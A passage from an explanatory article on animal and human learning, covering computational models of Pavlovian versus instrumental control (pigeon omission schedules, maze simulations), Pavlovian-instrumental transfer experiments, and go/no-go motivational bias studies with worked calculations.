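ω appears twice in the choice rule, so raising it both strengthens the pull towards the key and weakens the bird's preference for the rewarded action. With μ = 5 and ω = 0, the simulated bird pecks on 0.7% of trials. Weakening the instrumental preference to its level at ω = 0.8, without including the pull of v, raises this to 27%. Adding the pull raises it to 62%. A substantial part of the simulated misbehaviour therefore comes from the weaker preference for the rewarded action.

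*Reframing dopamine* describes a version that adds ωv to the action value without shrinking that value. In this version, a weight of 0.8 produces pecks on only about 16% of trials at μ = 5. An estimate of ω from one version of the model therefore cannot be used in another.

The difference also matters when the two controllers agree. Dayan and colleagues expect the Pavlovian term to speed up learning in such cases, but they did not simulate them, and their formula does not quite produce this effect. If pecking earned the grain, both qG and v would favour pecking, with a combined strength of (1 − ω)qG + ωv. But v also reflects the trials on which the bird failed to peck, so it can never exceed qG, and neither can the combination. The bird would therefore learn no faster than a purely instrumental one. Learning does speed up if ωv is added to the full action value instead.

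For punishment, the feedback loop changes sign. Suppose an animal hears a warning tone and gets a shock unless it acts. If it gets some shocks, v is negative, so adding ωv to the tendency to act makes acting less likely. *Reframing dopamine* points out that this feedback is positive, because failing to act brings more shocks, which lower v and make the next failure more likely.

The 2006 formula shows how much difference this can make if a shock counts as −1 and a successful escape as 0, a case that neither paper works out. With μ = 5 and ω = 0.8, the animal escapes on only about 6% of trials, whereas the pigeon with the same settings collects its grain on 38%. With ω = 0.2, the animal escapes on about 98% of trials, slightly better than the pigeon's 95%. Losing grain weakens the response that causes the loss, which limits the pigeon's losses, whereas shocks strengthen the response that causes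 them.

### A light that pulls an agent off its route

To show the same conflict over a longer course of action than a single peck, Dayan and colleagues also simulated an agent walking through a maze of 8 by 12 squares. The agent can step in four directions, and it stays where it is if it walks into a wall. Food lies just inside a fence shaped like the letter n, so from many squares the agent has to walk round the fence to reach it. The food has a value of 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each step the agent needs to reach it. Without Pavlovian influence, the agent takes close to the shortest route from any square.

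A light then turns on elsewhere in the maze. The light has previously come before food, so it attracts the agent. Each of the four possible steps now has two advantages, one for reaching the food and one for reaching the light. The model multiplies the first by 1 − ω and the second by ω, then adds them.

The agent still walks to the food when ω is small, but heads for the light from almost anywhere when ω is large. At values in between, the result depends on where it starts. Dayan and colleagues calculated, for every square, the probability that an agent starting there would reach the light before the food. They call the region where this is likely the light's "event horizon", after the boundary around a black hole. This region grows as ω rises.

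This example, which is not in the paper, shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the agent stands ten steps from the food and three from the light, in opposite directions. Reaching the food takes ten steps in total if the agent first steps towards it and twelve if it first steps away, so the difference in value is 0.9^10 − 0.9^12, or about 0.07. For the light, the same calculation with three and five steps gives about 0.14. The light therefore has the stronger pull when ω exceeds about 0.32. If the two distances are swapped, ω must exceed about 0.68. Cues pull more strongly at close range because a single step changes the value of a nearby goal more than that of a distant one.

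The agent in the maze knows the values from the start and learns nothing, so the simulation only shows what happens when the two sets of preferences interact. Dayan and colleagues list several other simplifications. They assume that the agent can see the light from every square, and they arbitrarily give the light and the food the same value. Real animals may also find their way using learning mechanisms that play no part in pressing levers or pecking keys. In a grid, one step often serves both goals, although the light also changed the agent's steps where the goals required opposite directions.

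The simulation's most awkward simplification is that the agent's Pavlovian tendency leads it along the best route to the light, including the way round the fence. Finding the best route is supposed to be the job of instrumental control. A fixed approach response would more plausibly take the agent straight towards the light and into the fence, as happened to Köhler's dog when the food lay just behind the wire. Dayan and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the best route as a convenient stand-in. The two routes would hardly differ away from the fence, but close to it the simulation probably overstates what Pavlovian control can do.

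### A second key

The 2006 model of the pigeon has only one key, but the Williamses' birds sometimes had two or three. Lesaint and colleagues object that the model doesn't specify how to treat extra keys. The modeller has to decide in advance whether pecking a new key counts as Pavlovian and whether it gets the same boost from v.

The obvious answer is to give every peck the same boost. With ω = 0.8 and μ = 5, the simulated bird chooses the harmless key on about 70% of trials, pecks the key that cancels grain on 26% and withholds on 4%. It therefore collects grain on about 74% of trials, up from 38%. This is roughly what the pigeons did, so the 2006 model can account for behaviour when a second key lights up together with the first.

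The extended model cannot explain how the birds responded to the key that stayed lit between trials. Pecking that key lost the birds no grain either, so the model treats it exactly like the harmless key and predicts that birds will prefer it to the key that cancels grain. The real birds ignored it and pecked the key that lost them food. To explain this, a model needs a separate value for each key, based on how well that key predicts grain.

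In the model by Lesaint and colleagues, each object in the chamber has its own value: the keys, the food cup and the grain itself. They call such objects features. When the bird directs an action at a feature, the value of that feature changes according to the prediction error that follows. This is the Pavlovian side of the model. On the instrumental side, the bird learns what each action leads to and plans the shortest way to the grain. The two sides combine much as they do in the 2006 model:

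tendency = (1 − ω) × advantage of the action + ω × value of the feature it is directed at

The advantage is the action's value minus that of the best action available, so the best action scores 0 and the others score less. Refraining from a peck gets no feature value. This rule serves the same purpose as the label on pecking in the 2006 model. Lesaint and colleagues likewise set it by hand, citing experiments in which people found it easier to act than to hold back.

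The model also splits the trial into steps. When the key lights up, the bird can go to the key, go to the food cup or wander about. If it goes to the key, it then either pecks and loses the grain, or refrains, walks to the cup and eats. The bird therefore loses the grain only by pecking the key, not by approaching it.

In *Modelling animal conditioning with factored representations in dual-learning systems*, Lesaint (2014) sets ω to 0.9 for birds that persist in pecking and 0.2 for birds that stop, with a discount factor of 0.9 for both. The thesis does not calculate how each kind of bird responds at the key, but these settings make it possible to do so. Refraining leads to grain two steps later, so its value is 0.81, while pecking has a value of 0. The advantage of pecking is therefore −0.81. For a bird with ω = 0.9, this counts for only −0.08, and the pull of the key outweighs it once the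 key's value exceeds 0.09. For a bird with ω = 0.2, it counts for −0.65, and the pull cannot exceed 0.2 even if the key is worth as much as the grain, so the bird may walk up to the key but will rarely peck it.

In the simulations, the birds with the higher weight lost almost half of the 50 rewards available in each session and did not improve over time. The others pecked a few times and then stopped. The birds that kept pecking went through the same loop as in the 2006 model, in which the key gained value whenever the bird held back and lost it whenever the bird pecked.

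With two keys, the planning side assigns the same value to approaching either one, because a bird that goes to the harmful key and doesn't peck it gets its grain just as soon. The feature values therefore determine which key the bird approaches, and they are higher for the harmless key, which is always followed by grain. When the experimenter swaps the keys, pecks at the formerly harmless key begin to cancel grain, its value drops, and the bird switches to the other key.

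For the key that stays lit, Lesaint and colleagues add a further assumption. Anything the bird can still see between trials, when no grain comes, loses part of its value before the next trial. The food cup loses 30% and the continuously lit key 20%. A key that goes dark between trials loses nothing and so attracts more pecks. When the continuously lit key was the only one available, most of the real birds pecked it, so Lesaint and colleagues chose percentages that keep it more attractive than the cup. The model therefore accommodates this result but did not predict it.

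### Why the values belong to objects

The model originally described rats that saw a lever for eight seconds before a food pellet arrived (Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues, 2014, *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*). Some rats went to the lever and others to the food tray, and both groups got every pellet. The modellers first needed two systems that would favour different behaviour. Combining a planner with an ordinary learner that values whole situations did not work, because with enough experience both arrive at the same values, so changing the weight given to each would not change behaviour.

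A version of the 2006 model with several steps per trial reproduced the choice between lever and tray. But it gave a Pavlovian boost only to the lever, while rats that prefer the tray nibble and sniff at it much as other rats do at the lever. Attaching values to objects lets both the lever and the tray become attractive, and the modeller doesn't have to specify the Pavlovian action in advance.

The model may also help explain why some animals approach a cue without touching it. Lesaint and colleagues cite a study by Gamzu and Schwam in which only one of four squirrel monkeys kept pressing a key when pressing it cancelled food, and only in the early sessions. The monkeys still turned towards the key and occasionally went up to it. In the model, this happens if the key has enough value to draw the animal closer but not enough to outweigh the disadvantage of pressing it. Gamzu and Schwam suggested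 a simpler explanation, that pigeons eat by pecking but monkeys do not eat by pressing things. The model cannot distinguish the two explanations because it does not represent the form of the response.

### How far the evidence supports the second model

One experiment supports the assumption that the food tray loses value between trials because the animal keeps finding it empty. If so, longer intervals should make the tray less attractive and shift animals towards the lever. Lee, Gentry and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval*, trained seven rats with 60 seconds between trials and twelve with 120 seconds. As predicted, the rats with the longer interval favoured the lever more on all four measures. They also spent about 15 seconds of each interval at the tray, compared with 7 seconds in the other group.

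This supports the assumption, but less firmly than it may seem, because doubling the interval also makes food rarer. The lever's appearance then becomes a stronger signal of food, which might attract rats to the lever even if the tray lost no value. Blocking the tray with a door between trials would be a cleaner test. Lesaint and colleagues predict that with such a door, pigeons would peck less at a key when pecking it loses them grain.

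The result also does not show that two systems are at work. Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019), in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model*, simulated the experiment and found that the effect comes entirely from the feature values. An agent with no planning system also showed it. However, the model did not match how rats behave within a trial. Rats with the shorter interval tended to visit the tray first and then the lever. The original model allows only one response per trial, and when Cinotti and colleagues let it choose twice, the simulated rats went to the tray more in the second half of the trial.

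The evidence for the model is weaker still in pigeons. Lesaint and colleagues tuned the model's settings by hand because they had no trial-by-trial records to fit. They also concede that no result from omission experiments with pigeons requires a planner, since a simpler instrumental learner would end up with the same values. The model does not represent time, so it cannot explain how quickly the birds peck or why they need some time before they start.

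Some models do without a weight between controllers. In *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, Okitsu and Sakai (2026) built a single system that looks a few steps ahead and uses learned state values for everything beyond that. Their simulated animal learns to approach the food tray when a cue comes on, and food cues affect how often it presses a lever.

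But the animal approaches the tray because it can eat sooner there, so it is still choosing the action for its consequences. If approaching cancelled the food, that reason would disappear, and nothing else in the system would obviously keep the animal going back. The omission schedule is therefore a demanding test for any model of this kind. In both the 2006 model and its successor, the simulated pigeon keeps pecking only because part of its tendency to peck does not depend on the outcome of pecking.

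## What is Pavlovian-instrumental transfer?

Pavlovian-instrumental transfer is the effect of a cue for reward or punishment on an action the animal learned separately. In a transfer experiment, the animal learns about the cue and the action at different times, and the cue does not change the action's outcome. The omission schedule cannot isolate this effect, because each peck also changes how well the light predicts grain.

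### The three phases

Corbit and Balleine (2005), in *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions*, trained hungry rats in the usual three phases. In the first, a rat might learn that the left lever brings food pellets and the right lever brings sugar water. At first every press produces a reward, but by the end only about one in ten does.

In the second phase, the rat hears three sounds, each for two minutes at a time. During a tone, pellets arrive about every 30 seconds, whatever the rat does. During white noise it gets sugar water, and during a clicking sound it gets a salted starch solution that neither lever has produced.

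In the third phase, the rat has a lever again and the sounds come on from time to time, but no food arrives. The experimenters measure the rate of pressing during each sound and subtract the rate in silence. They leave out the food because it could reward the rat for pressing during a particular sound, which would make the sound part of the instrumental task. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that a simple habit cannot explain the effect either, since the animal had never performed the action while the cue was present before the test.

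### General and specific transfer

Rats with undamaged brains pressed the pellet lever more when they heard the sound for pellets, and the sugar-water lever more when they heard the sound for sugar water. This is specific transfer, in which a cue favours the action that earns the same outcome. The third sound, which predicted a food that neither lever earned, increased pressing in general, an effect called general transfer. *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer* (Campese and Laurent, 2023) limits general transfer to actions with the same kind of motive as the cue, so a cue for one food can increase work for another.

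The sound for pellets did not increase pressing on the sugar-water lever, which is puzzling if a food cue invigorates work for any food. Corbit and Balleine suggest that when a cue brings one action to mind, it inhibits the others. *The three principles of action* objects that this names the effect without explaining it, and that a leading model of transfer contains nothing that would produce it.

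Corbit and Balleine wanted to settle a disagreement about the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about rewards and threats. Some laboratories had found that damage to its basolateral part abolished transfer, while others had found that only damage to its central nucleus did. The first group of laboratories had trained rats on two actions that each earned a different food, and the second had used one lever and one cue, so they might have been measuring different kinds of transfer.

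Corbit and Balleine measured both kinds of transfer in the same animals. They destroyed cells in the basolateral amygdala of 12 rats and in the central nucleus of another 12, and gave 12 more a sham operation. They later excluded four rats because the damage was on one side only. Rats with basolateral damage no longer favoured the matching lever, but the third sound still made them press more. Rats with damage to the central nucleus still favoured the matching lever, but the third sound no longer had a clear effect.

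All three groups had learned the levers and the sounds about equally well. The two lesions had opposite effects, so it is also unlikely that one kind of transfer is simply more fragile than the other. But the separation may not be complete, because specific transfer was somewhat weaker in rats with damage to the central nucleus than in undamaged rats.

In a companion experiment, rats ate their fill of one of the two foods before choosing between the levers. Undamaged rats pressed less for that food, but rats with basolateral damage pressed both levers about equally. The damaged rats could still tell the foods apart, since they ate less of the one they had just had. Specific transfer and goal-directed control therefore seem to depend on some of the same brain tissue.

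### Cues for punishment

A cue that predicts punishment usually makes an animal work less for reward. William Estes and Skinner described this effect, called conditioned suppression, in 1941. Campese, Gonzaga and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of instrumental responding by a conditioned threat stimulus*, taught rats that a tone came before a foot shock. When the tone later sounded while the rats were licking for sugar water, they licked less. Damage to either the lateral or the central amygdala weakened this effect. Damage to the lateral part on one side of the brain and the central part on the other also weakened it, which suggests that the two parts have to work together.

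Conditioned suppression doesn't necessarily mean that the rat wants the sugar water less, since a rat that freezes at the tone cannot lick.

Such a cue can also make an animal more active. In *Lesions of lateral or central amygdala abolish aversive Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer in rats*, Campese, Kim and colleagues (2014) studied how a cue for shock drives an avoidance action that the rats had learned separately. Both effects could arise because the cue favours actions that serve safety over actions that serve reward, or because it favours moving away over moving closer. These explanations are hard to separate in such experiments, because animals usually approach food and move away from danger.

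### The mushroom task

In *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence*, Huys, Cools and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which moving away earned as much as approaching. They analysed data from 46 people, who sorted pictures of good and bad mushrooms on a computer. Usually, a correct choice won 20 cents and a wrong one lost 20 cents, and for some participants this was true on every trial.

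In the approach block, people could move the cursor onto a mushroom and click to collect it, or do nothing and leave it. In the withdrawal block, they got the mushroom unless they acted. For 24 of them, acting meant moving the cursor away from the mushroom and clicking in an empty box on the other side. The other 22 began each trial by holding down the mouse button and got rid of the mushroom by letting go. In both blocks, acting was correct for half the mushrooms and doing nothing for the other half.

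In a separate phase of each block, people watched five abstract patterns, each with its own tone. Each pattern was followed by a different outcome: a gain of €1, a gain of 10 cents, nothing, a loss of 10 cents or a loss of €1. When asked to pick the better of two patterns, people almost always chose correctly.

They then sorted mushrooms again with one of the patterns filling the whole background, so moving the cursor could not bring them closer to it or further from it. They no longer saw whether they had won or lost, but they knew that their choices still counted.

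Backgrounds that predicted a gain made people more likely to collect mushrooms and less likely to throw them away, while backgrounds that predicted a loss had the opposite effect.

These opposite effects fit the explanation that a predicted gain or loss favours a particular kind of action. They rule out two simpler explanations. If a reward cue just made people more active, it would have increased both collecting and throwing away. If it favoured actions that had earned rewards, it should have had the same effect in both blocks, because collecting and throwing away had been equally rewarding.

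Huys and colleagues also fitted a model to the choices. With the function σ from the pigeon model, it can be written as:

p(act) = σ(Q(act) − Q(do nothing) + b + f)

The Q values come from sorting the mushrooms, b is a constant bias towards or against acting, and f is the effect of the background. The model has a separate f for each of the five patterns in each block, so it does not require larger sums to have larger effects or the effects to reverse between blocks, although the estimated effects did reverse.

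This supports an assumption that Dayan and colleagues built into their 2006 model, which added the state value only to the tendency to peck. But the mushroom task lacks the pigeon's feedback loop, because people's actions don't change what a background predicts.

The expected pattern was much more consistent for approach than for withdrawal, appearing in 45 of the 46 people in the approach block but only 30 in the withdrawal block. Of the 24 people who withdrew by moving the cursor away, 14 showed it, although the effect did not differ reliably between the two ways of withdrawing. It is also unclear whether the effect depends on the direction of the movement or on the idea of collecting or discarding something, because the two always went together.

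During training, people were already reluctant to throw mushrooms away before any backgrounds appeared, although they learned equally well in both blocks. They also seemed to learn how to sort the mushrooms almost entirely from their wins. The estimated effect of losses on this learning was indistinguishable from zero, although losses were just as informative. Yet they knew very well which patterns predicted a loss, and those patterns changed their behaviour.

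Huys and colleagues did not test people who could, at best, avoid losing money. The researchers expect losses to matter more for learning in that case, and the effects of the backgrounds might change too.

### Automatic effect or inference?

Researchers agree that transfer happens but disagree about why, especially in people. One view is that it is automatic, with a cue's learned value directly invigorating behaviour in general transfer and a chain of associations producing specific transfer. Seabrooke, Le Pelley and colleagues (2017) describe this chain in *Evidence of a goal-directed process in human Pavlovian-instrumental transfer* before arguing against it. On this account, a picture of popcorn brings popcorn to mind, and that thought triggers the action that used to produce it. The chain depends only on what the outcome is, not on how good it is, so specific transfer is hard to reconcile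 with the idea that one learned value drives everything.

On the other view, people infer from the picture that popcorn is now easier to get, and they press the popcorn key because they think it will produce popcorn.

Both accounts predict specific transfer as long as people want the popcorn. To tell them apart, experimenters make the popcorn unappealing after training (devaluation). If the chain doesn't depend on the food's value, the cue should still push people towards the popcorn key. If people are drawing an inference instead, they have no obvious reason to choose food they dislike, however easy it is to get.

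### When the outcome loses its value

In rats, specific transfer survives devaluation. Lingawi, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, let rats eat their fill for an hour before the test. General transfer disappeared, even in rats that had filled up on a food not used in training. Specific transfer weakened but did not disappear. When rats were full of only one of the two foods, the cue for that food still biased them towards the lever that earned it. One explanation is that the food's identity determines which lever the rat favours during the cue, while its value affects how vigorously the rat presses.

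The evidence on general transfer is mixed. In an earlier study by Peter Holland, general transfer survived devaluation that made the food unappealing by pairing it with sickness. Lingawi and colleagues suspect that this method reduces the motivation to work for food less than a full stomach does.

The first experiment by Seabrooke and colleagues in 2017 also seemed to favour the automatic account. People learned to press one key for crisps and another for popcorn. The experimenters then coated one of the foods in a paste of ground cloves and oil, had people taste it and told them, falsely, that they would have to eat everything they earned. People then mostly chose the other food, but a picture of the spoiled food still increased choices of it by about 13 percentage points, compared with a neutral picture. A picture of the good food increased choices of that food by about 19 points, and the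 difference between the two effects was not reliable.

Seabrooke and colleagues think this comparison is misleading because people already favoured the good food. If someone chooses the good food 80% of the time without a cue, a cue for it can raise that by at most 20 percentage points, while a cue for the spoiled food can change their choices much more.

A rough calculation from the reported averages supports them. People chose the good food on about 74% of trials with the neutral picture, 93% with the picture of the good food and 61% with the picture of the spoiled food. In the softmax rule, a shift from 74% to 93% requires the quantity inside σ to change by about 1.6, while a shift from 74% to 61% requires a change of about 0.6. By this measure, the picture of the spoiled food had less than half the effect of the picture of the good food. Averaging across people can distort this calculation,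 but equal changes in percentage points are poor evidence of equal effects.

In their second experiment, Seabrooke and colleagues removed the imbalance. Each key now earned two foods, one of which the researchers later spoiled. They then showed a cue for one key's good food together with a cue for the other key's spoiled food. People chose the key for the good food, whereas an automatic chain that ignores value should favour both keys equally. In a third experiment, people avoided a spoiled food when a cue signalled it.

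Other researchers objected that showing two cues at once might encourage people to deliberate in a way they normally would not. So in *Goal-directed control in Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, Seabrooke, Hogarth and colleagues repeated the balanced design with 40 students, showing only one cue at a time. Cues for good foods made students more likely to press the keys that earned those foods, while cues for spoiled foods had no detectable effect.

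This is good evidence that value matters to specific transfer in people, but it doesn't completely rule out an automatic effect. Someone who believes that a key is about to produce disgusting food has a reason to press the other key, which could cancel out an automatic pull towards the first. But if people saw the spoiled food as merely worthless, they might have had no reason to avoid it, and an automatic pull would then have been visible.

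The first experiment is also a problem for the inferential account, because people sometimes chose food they disliked and thought they would have to eat. Seabrooke and colleagues propose that how likely an outcome seems and how good it is contribute separately to choice. A cue could then favour a spoiled food simply by making it seem available. This fits the result, but someone who chose this way would not be weighing outcomes very sensibly, since a higher chance of getting something unpleasant should count against an action.

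In *Human appetitive Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, Mahlberg, Seabrooke and colleagues review the human experiments and conclude that the results favour a goal-directed process. The balanced experiments make this the better-supported view of specific transfer in people. It is harder to extend to rats, which still respond to the cue for a food just after eating their fill of it.

### When the cue stops predicting

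Experimenters can also leave the food as it is and extinguish the cue by repeatedly presenting it without the food. Someone who uses the cue to infer what is available should then stop relying on it. Earlier studies in both animals and people mostly found that transfer changed little after extinction.

In *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT), instrumental outcome devaluation* (González, Garre-Frutos and colleagues, 2025), 56 people did an online task in which they tilted a virtual vending machine one way for one snack and the other way for another. They learned which colours of the machine predicted which snack, and then saw some of those colours again when the machine was empty. The test showed two machines together, one in a colour that still predicted a snack and one in an extinguished colour that used to predict the other snack.

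In each six-second period, people made about 16 responses for the snack with the valid cue and about 10 for the other snack. Before the colours appeared, the average was about 14. The difference was larger among people who could correctly report what the colours now meant, as the inferential account predicts.

The difference was smaller in people who scored high on negative urgency, a tendency to act rashly when upset. The correlation was −0.28, so negative urgency accounted for only about 8% of the variation between people. González and colleagues suggest that emotional impulsiveness may make transfer more automatic. But people who had learned less about the colours would also show a smaller difference, and a correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

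The test also doesn't establish that extinguished cues lost all their influence. Each one competed with a cue that was still valid, which could have outweighed any influence that remained. Responses could also have fallen below 14 because people were busy responding for the other snack. Showing the extinguished colour alone would better test whether it still had any effect.

In a companion experiment with 58 people, González and colleagues found specific transfer but no general transfer. A colour that predicted a third snack did not increase responding, perhaps because people realised that tilting the machine had never produced that snack. People with stronger specific transfer tended to adjust their behaviour more when the experimenters later devalued a snack by showing cockroaches running over it. This again suggests that specific transfer in this task was closer to goal-directed choice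 than to a reflex.

### When does following the cue cost anything?

Most transfer experiments do not put the cue in conflict with the animal's interests. A rat that presses the pellet lever during the sound paired with pellets loses nothing, because neither lever delivers food during the test and both earned food in training that a hungry rat would eat. The experiment shows that a cue can influence an action, but not that the animal will, like the pigeons, give up food because of the cue.

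A cue hurts performance when it favours the wrong response. In the mushroom task, this happens when a background that predicts a gain appears behind a mushroom that the person should leave alone. Peng, He and colleagues (2022) used a similar task in *Obsessive-compulsive disorder is characterized by decreased Pavlovian influence on instrumental behavior*, with good and bad shells that people collected by pressing a key repeatedly. Good, bad and neutral backgrounds appeared equally often with each shell, so the background favoured the right response on a third of trials and the wrong one on another third.

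Such a cue can hurt accuracy more than it helps. Suppose someone responds correctly on 80% of trials with a neutral background, and a good or bad background changes the quantity inside σ by 1. Accuracy rises to about 92% when the background favours the right response but falls to about 60% when it favours the wrong one. The average is about 76%, slightly worse than with no influence. Peng and colleagues found a weaker influence in 30 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder than in 31 healthy people, which could be an advantage for the patients in this task.

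Whether a threat impairs performance can also depend on how much time people have. In *Aversive Pavlovian Responses Affect Human Instrumental Motor Performance* (Rigoli, Pavone and Pezzulo, 2012), 38 people had to press a button while a moving ball was inside a circle. A colour signalled whether a mistake would bring an electric shock. In the first block, the threat of shock lowered success with fast balls from 32% to 27% but raised it with slow balls from 46% to 50%. The second block showed the same pattern.

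With fast balls, people therefore did worse when mistakes were punished. But this was not a pure test of transfer, because the colour also changed the consequence of a mistake. The threat gave people a reason to try harder, and it could have disrupted their timing through pressure, distraction or a Pavlovian response.

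## Do people show the same bias?

Most people do. They find it easier to learn to act when they can win something, and to learn to hold back when they can lose something. The standard test is a go/no-go task, in which people learn by trial and error when to press a key and when not to. The cue in this task gains its value while the person is still learning what to do, as the pigeon's lit key did, whereas in most transfer experiments the cue has its value before the test begins.

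### The four conditions

*Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues, 2012) tested 47 adults. On each trial, one of four abstract pictures appeared for a second. A circle then appeared on the left or right of the screen, and the person had a second to press the key for that side or do nothing. With two of the pictures, the person could win £1 or nothing, and with the other two, they could lose £1 or nothing. In each pair, one picture called for a press and the other for holding back, which made four conditions: act to win, hold back to win, act to avoid loss, and hold back to avoid loss.

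The correct choice brought the better outcome 80% of the time, and the wrong choice 20% of the time. Participants knew that the feedback was unreliable and that either response could be correct, but they had to work out the correct response to each picture. They saw each picture 60 times.

Holding back to win is the human counterpart of the omission schedule, because the picture predicts a reward that responding makes less likely. Holding back also raises the picture's value, as it did with the pigeon's lit key. The match isn't exact, because a peck always cancelled the pigeon's grain, whereas a wrong press still won £1 a fifth of the time. The picture also disappeared before people could respond, so pressing the key did not bring them closer to it. A Pavlovian response in this task would therefore have to be a general readiness to act.

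After several blocks of trials, people were nearly perfect at acting to win but, on average, close to chance at holding back to win. Performance in the two loss conditions was in between and about equal, according to the summary in *Interindividual differences in Pavlovian influence on learning are consistent* (Saeedpour, Hossein and colleagues, 2023). A general liking for pressing keys cannot explain this, because it would make holding back to win and holding back to avoid a loss equally hard. A greater interest in wins than in losses cannot explain it either, because it would help people both act to win and hold back to win.

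Individuals differed widely around these averages. Guitart-Masip and colleagues counted people as learners if they chose correctly on 60% of trials overall, and on 80% of trials in the second half in every condition. Only 26 of the 47 qualified. Two of the others held back so rarely in the hold-back-to-win condition that the researchers could not use their data in one of the brain-imaging analyses. Yet both chose correctly more than 80% of the time in each of the other three conditions. They resemble the pigeons that kept pecking, although 60 trials is a much shorter test.

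### The standard model

Guitart-Masip and colleagues fitted six models to the choices. The best one gives each response a weight:

W(act) = Q(act) + b + πV

W(hold back) = Q(hold back)

p(act) = σ(W(act) − W(hold back))

The Q values are the learned action values, b is a general bias towards acting, and V is the state value of the picture. The number π sets how strongly V affects the tendency to act. It works like ω in the pigeon model, except that raising π does not weaken the instrumental preference. The full model also allows for random slips, which the following example leaves out.

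Suppose, for illustration, that winning £1 counts as 5 for someone, losing £1 counts as −5, and b = 0.4. In the hold-back-to-win condition, holding back wins on 80% of trials and pressing on 20%, so their action values settle at 4 and 1. Without a Pavlovian influence, the weights are 4 for holding back and 1.4 for pressing, and the person holds back about 93% of the time.

Now let π = 1. If the person has been holding back on every recent trial, V is also 4, and the weight of pressing rises to 1 + 0.4 + 4 = 5.4. This exceeds the weight of 4 for holding back, so the person presses with a probability of about 0.80, despite having learned the values of both actions correctly. Any π above 0.65 would reverse the preference. Because pressing wins less money, V then falls, and behaviour settles at about 51% correct.

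The same calculation for all four conditions gives these long-run rates of correct choices:

| Condition | π = 0 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act to win | 97% | over 99% |
| Hold back to win | 93% | 51% |
| Act to avoid loss | 97% | 89% |
| Hold back to avoid loss | 93% | 98% |

The example reproduces the near-perfect and near-chance results, but not the equal performance in the two loss conditions. The bias does less harm when people must act to avoid a loss, because successfully avoiding losses brings V closer to zero, which weakens the bias.

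The model predicted the choices of 43 of the 47 participants better than chance. It also did better than a model that left out π but allowed people to differ in their sensitivity to wins and losses.

### Biased responses or biased learning?

The same pattern could arise even if the cue had no direct effect on action. People might learn more from a reward after acting than after doing nothing, and less from a punishment after doing nothing than after acting. Such a bias would make some sense, because actions often cause rewards and holding back often prevents harm. But someone who wrongly held back and lost £1 would learn little from the loss and keep holding back. In the hold-back-to-win condition, the occasional lucky win after a wrong press would reinforce pressing too strongly.

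These accounts are hard to separate if there is only one way to act. Swart, Froböse and colleagues therefore gave people two keys in *Catecholaminergic challenge uncovers distinct Pavlovian and instrumental mechanisms of motivated (in)action* (2017). Some pictures called for the left key, some for the right and some for neither. A cue that makes people more ready to act should increase presses on both keys, including the wrong one. Biased learning should mainly increase presses on whichever key had brought a reward.

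The 106 participants did the task twice, once after taking the drug methylphenidate and once after a placebo. A coloured border told them whether a picture offered a win or threatened a loss. They pressed more for the win pictures from the first trial, before they had any outcomes to learn from. They also pressed both the correct and incorrect keys more often for these pictures. Both findings support a response bias, which acts directly on the choice.

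However, the model that fitted best also included biased learning. Its typical learning rate was 0.034 after a rewarded press and 0.008 after a punished failure to press, compared with 0.021 otherwise. Adding biased learning reduced the median estimate of π from 0.47 to 0.12. Studies that fit only the response bias may therefore attribute some effects of learning to the cue. In the fitted model, the response bias had most influence early in the task, while that of biased learning grew as its effects accumulated.

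A similar task in *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior* provides another hint of biased learning. After training, people chose between pairs of picture cues and tended to prefer those that had required a press. Differences in how much they had earned from the cues could not explain this preference. A bias that affected only responses would not obviously create it, but people might also have come to like the cues simply because they had acted on them.

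The most recent comparison favours the response bias. In *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback*, Vahedi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) gave 28 people feedback half a second after the screen confirmed their choice, and another 28 after six and a half seconds. They expected the longer delay to weaken the bias, because learning from delayed feedback seems to depend less on the striatum, a deep brain region that many researchers think produces the bias.

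Both groups showed a clear bias. Across the two groups, the odds of correctly pressing were about six times higher when people could win than when they could lose, while the odds of correctly holding back were about three times higher when they could lose than when they could win. Vahedi and colleagues found no difference between immediate and delayed feedback, but their estimate was too uncertain to rule one out.

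A model with only a response bias fitted the data better than models with only biased learning or with both. It beat the next best model, which had only biased learning, by 142.75 points on a measure that penalises extra parameters. That is about 2.5 points per person, and the biased-learning model fitted some individuals better.

People's reactions to feedback gave mixed evidence for biased learning. After a win, they were more likely to repeat a press than a decision not to press, as biased learning predicts. But the same was true after a loss, when biased learning predicts the opposite. A general preference for pressing would explain both results. The researchers also expected biased learning to produce stronger processing of feedback after actions, but the electrical brain responses they examined did not show this.

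Vahedi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Peterburs and colleagues in which people showed the bias after learning only by observation. Biased learning from one's own actions cannot explain that result, because these people made no choices while they learned.

Still, Vahedi and colleagues used a task with only one kind of press, the design that Swart and colleagues had criticised. The two-key experiment is a better test of whether biased learning exists, and it found evidence for both biases. The response bias is better established because it appeared before people had anything to learn from, and biased learning probably adds to it.

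### Can the task measure individuals?

The difference between the four conditions has replicated well at the group level. Saeedpour and colleagues found it in 146 people who did the task online. People also pressed more for win cues in the sham session of a brain-stimulation study, *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*. But to link the bias to personality or illness, researchers also need individual differences to be stable, so that a person with a strong bias relative to other people still has one a few weeks later.

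In the online study, 114 people came back after two weeks. The correlation between their two scores was 0.40 when Saeedpour and colleagues calculated the bias from accuracy, and 0.25 when they estimated it with a model. Psychologists usually want a correlation of at least 0.7 between repeated tests. At 0.25, the first score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the second. Many people still found it difficult to hold back to win in the second session, when a quarter of them were correct on 21% of those trials or fewer.

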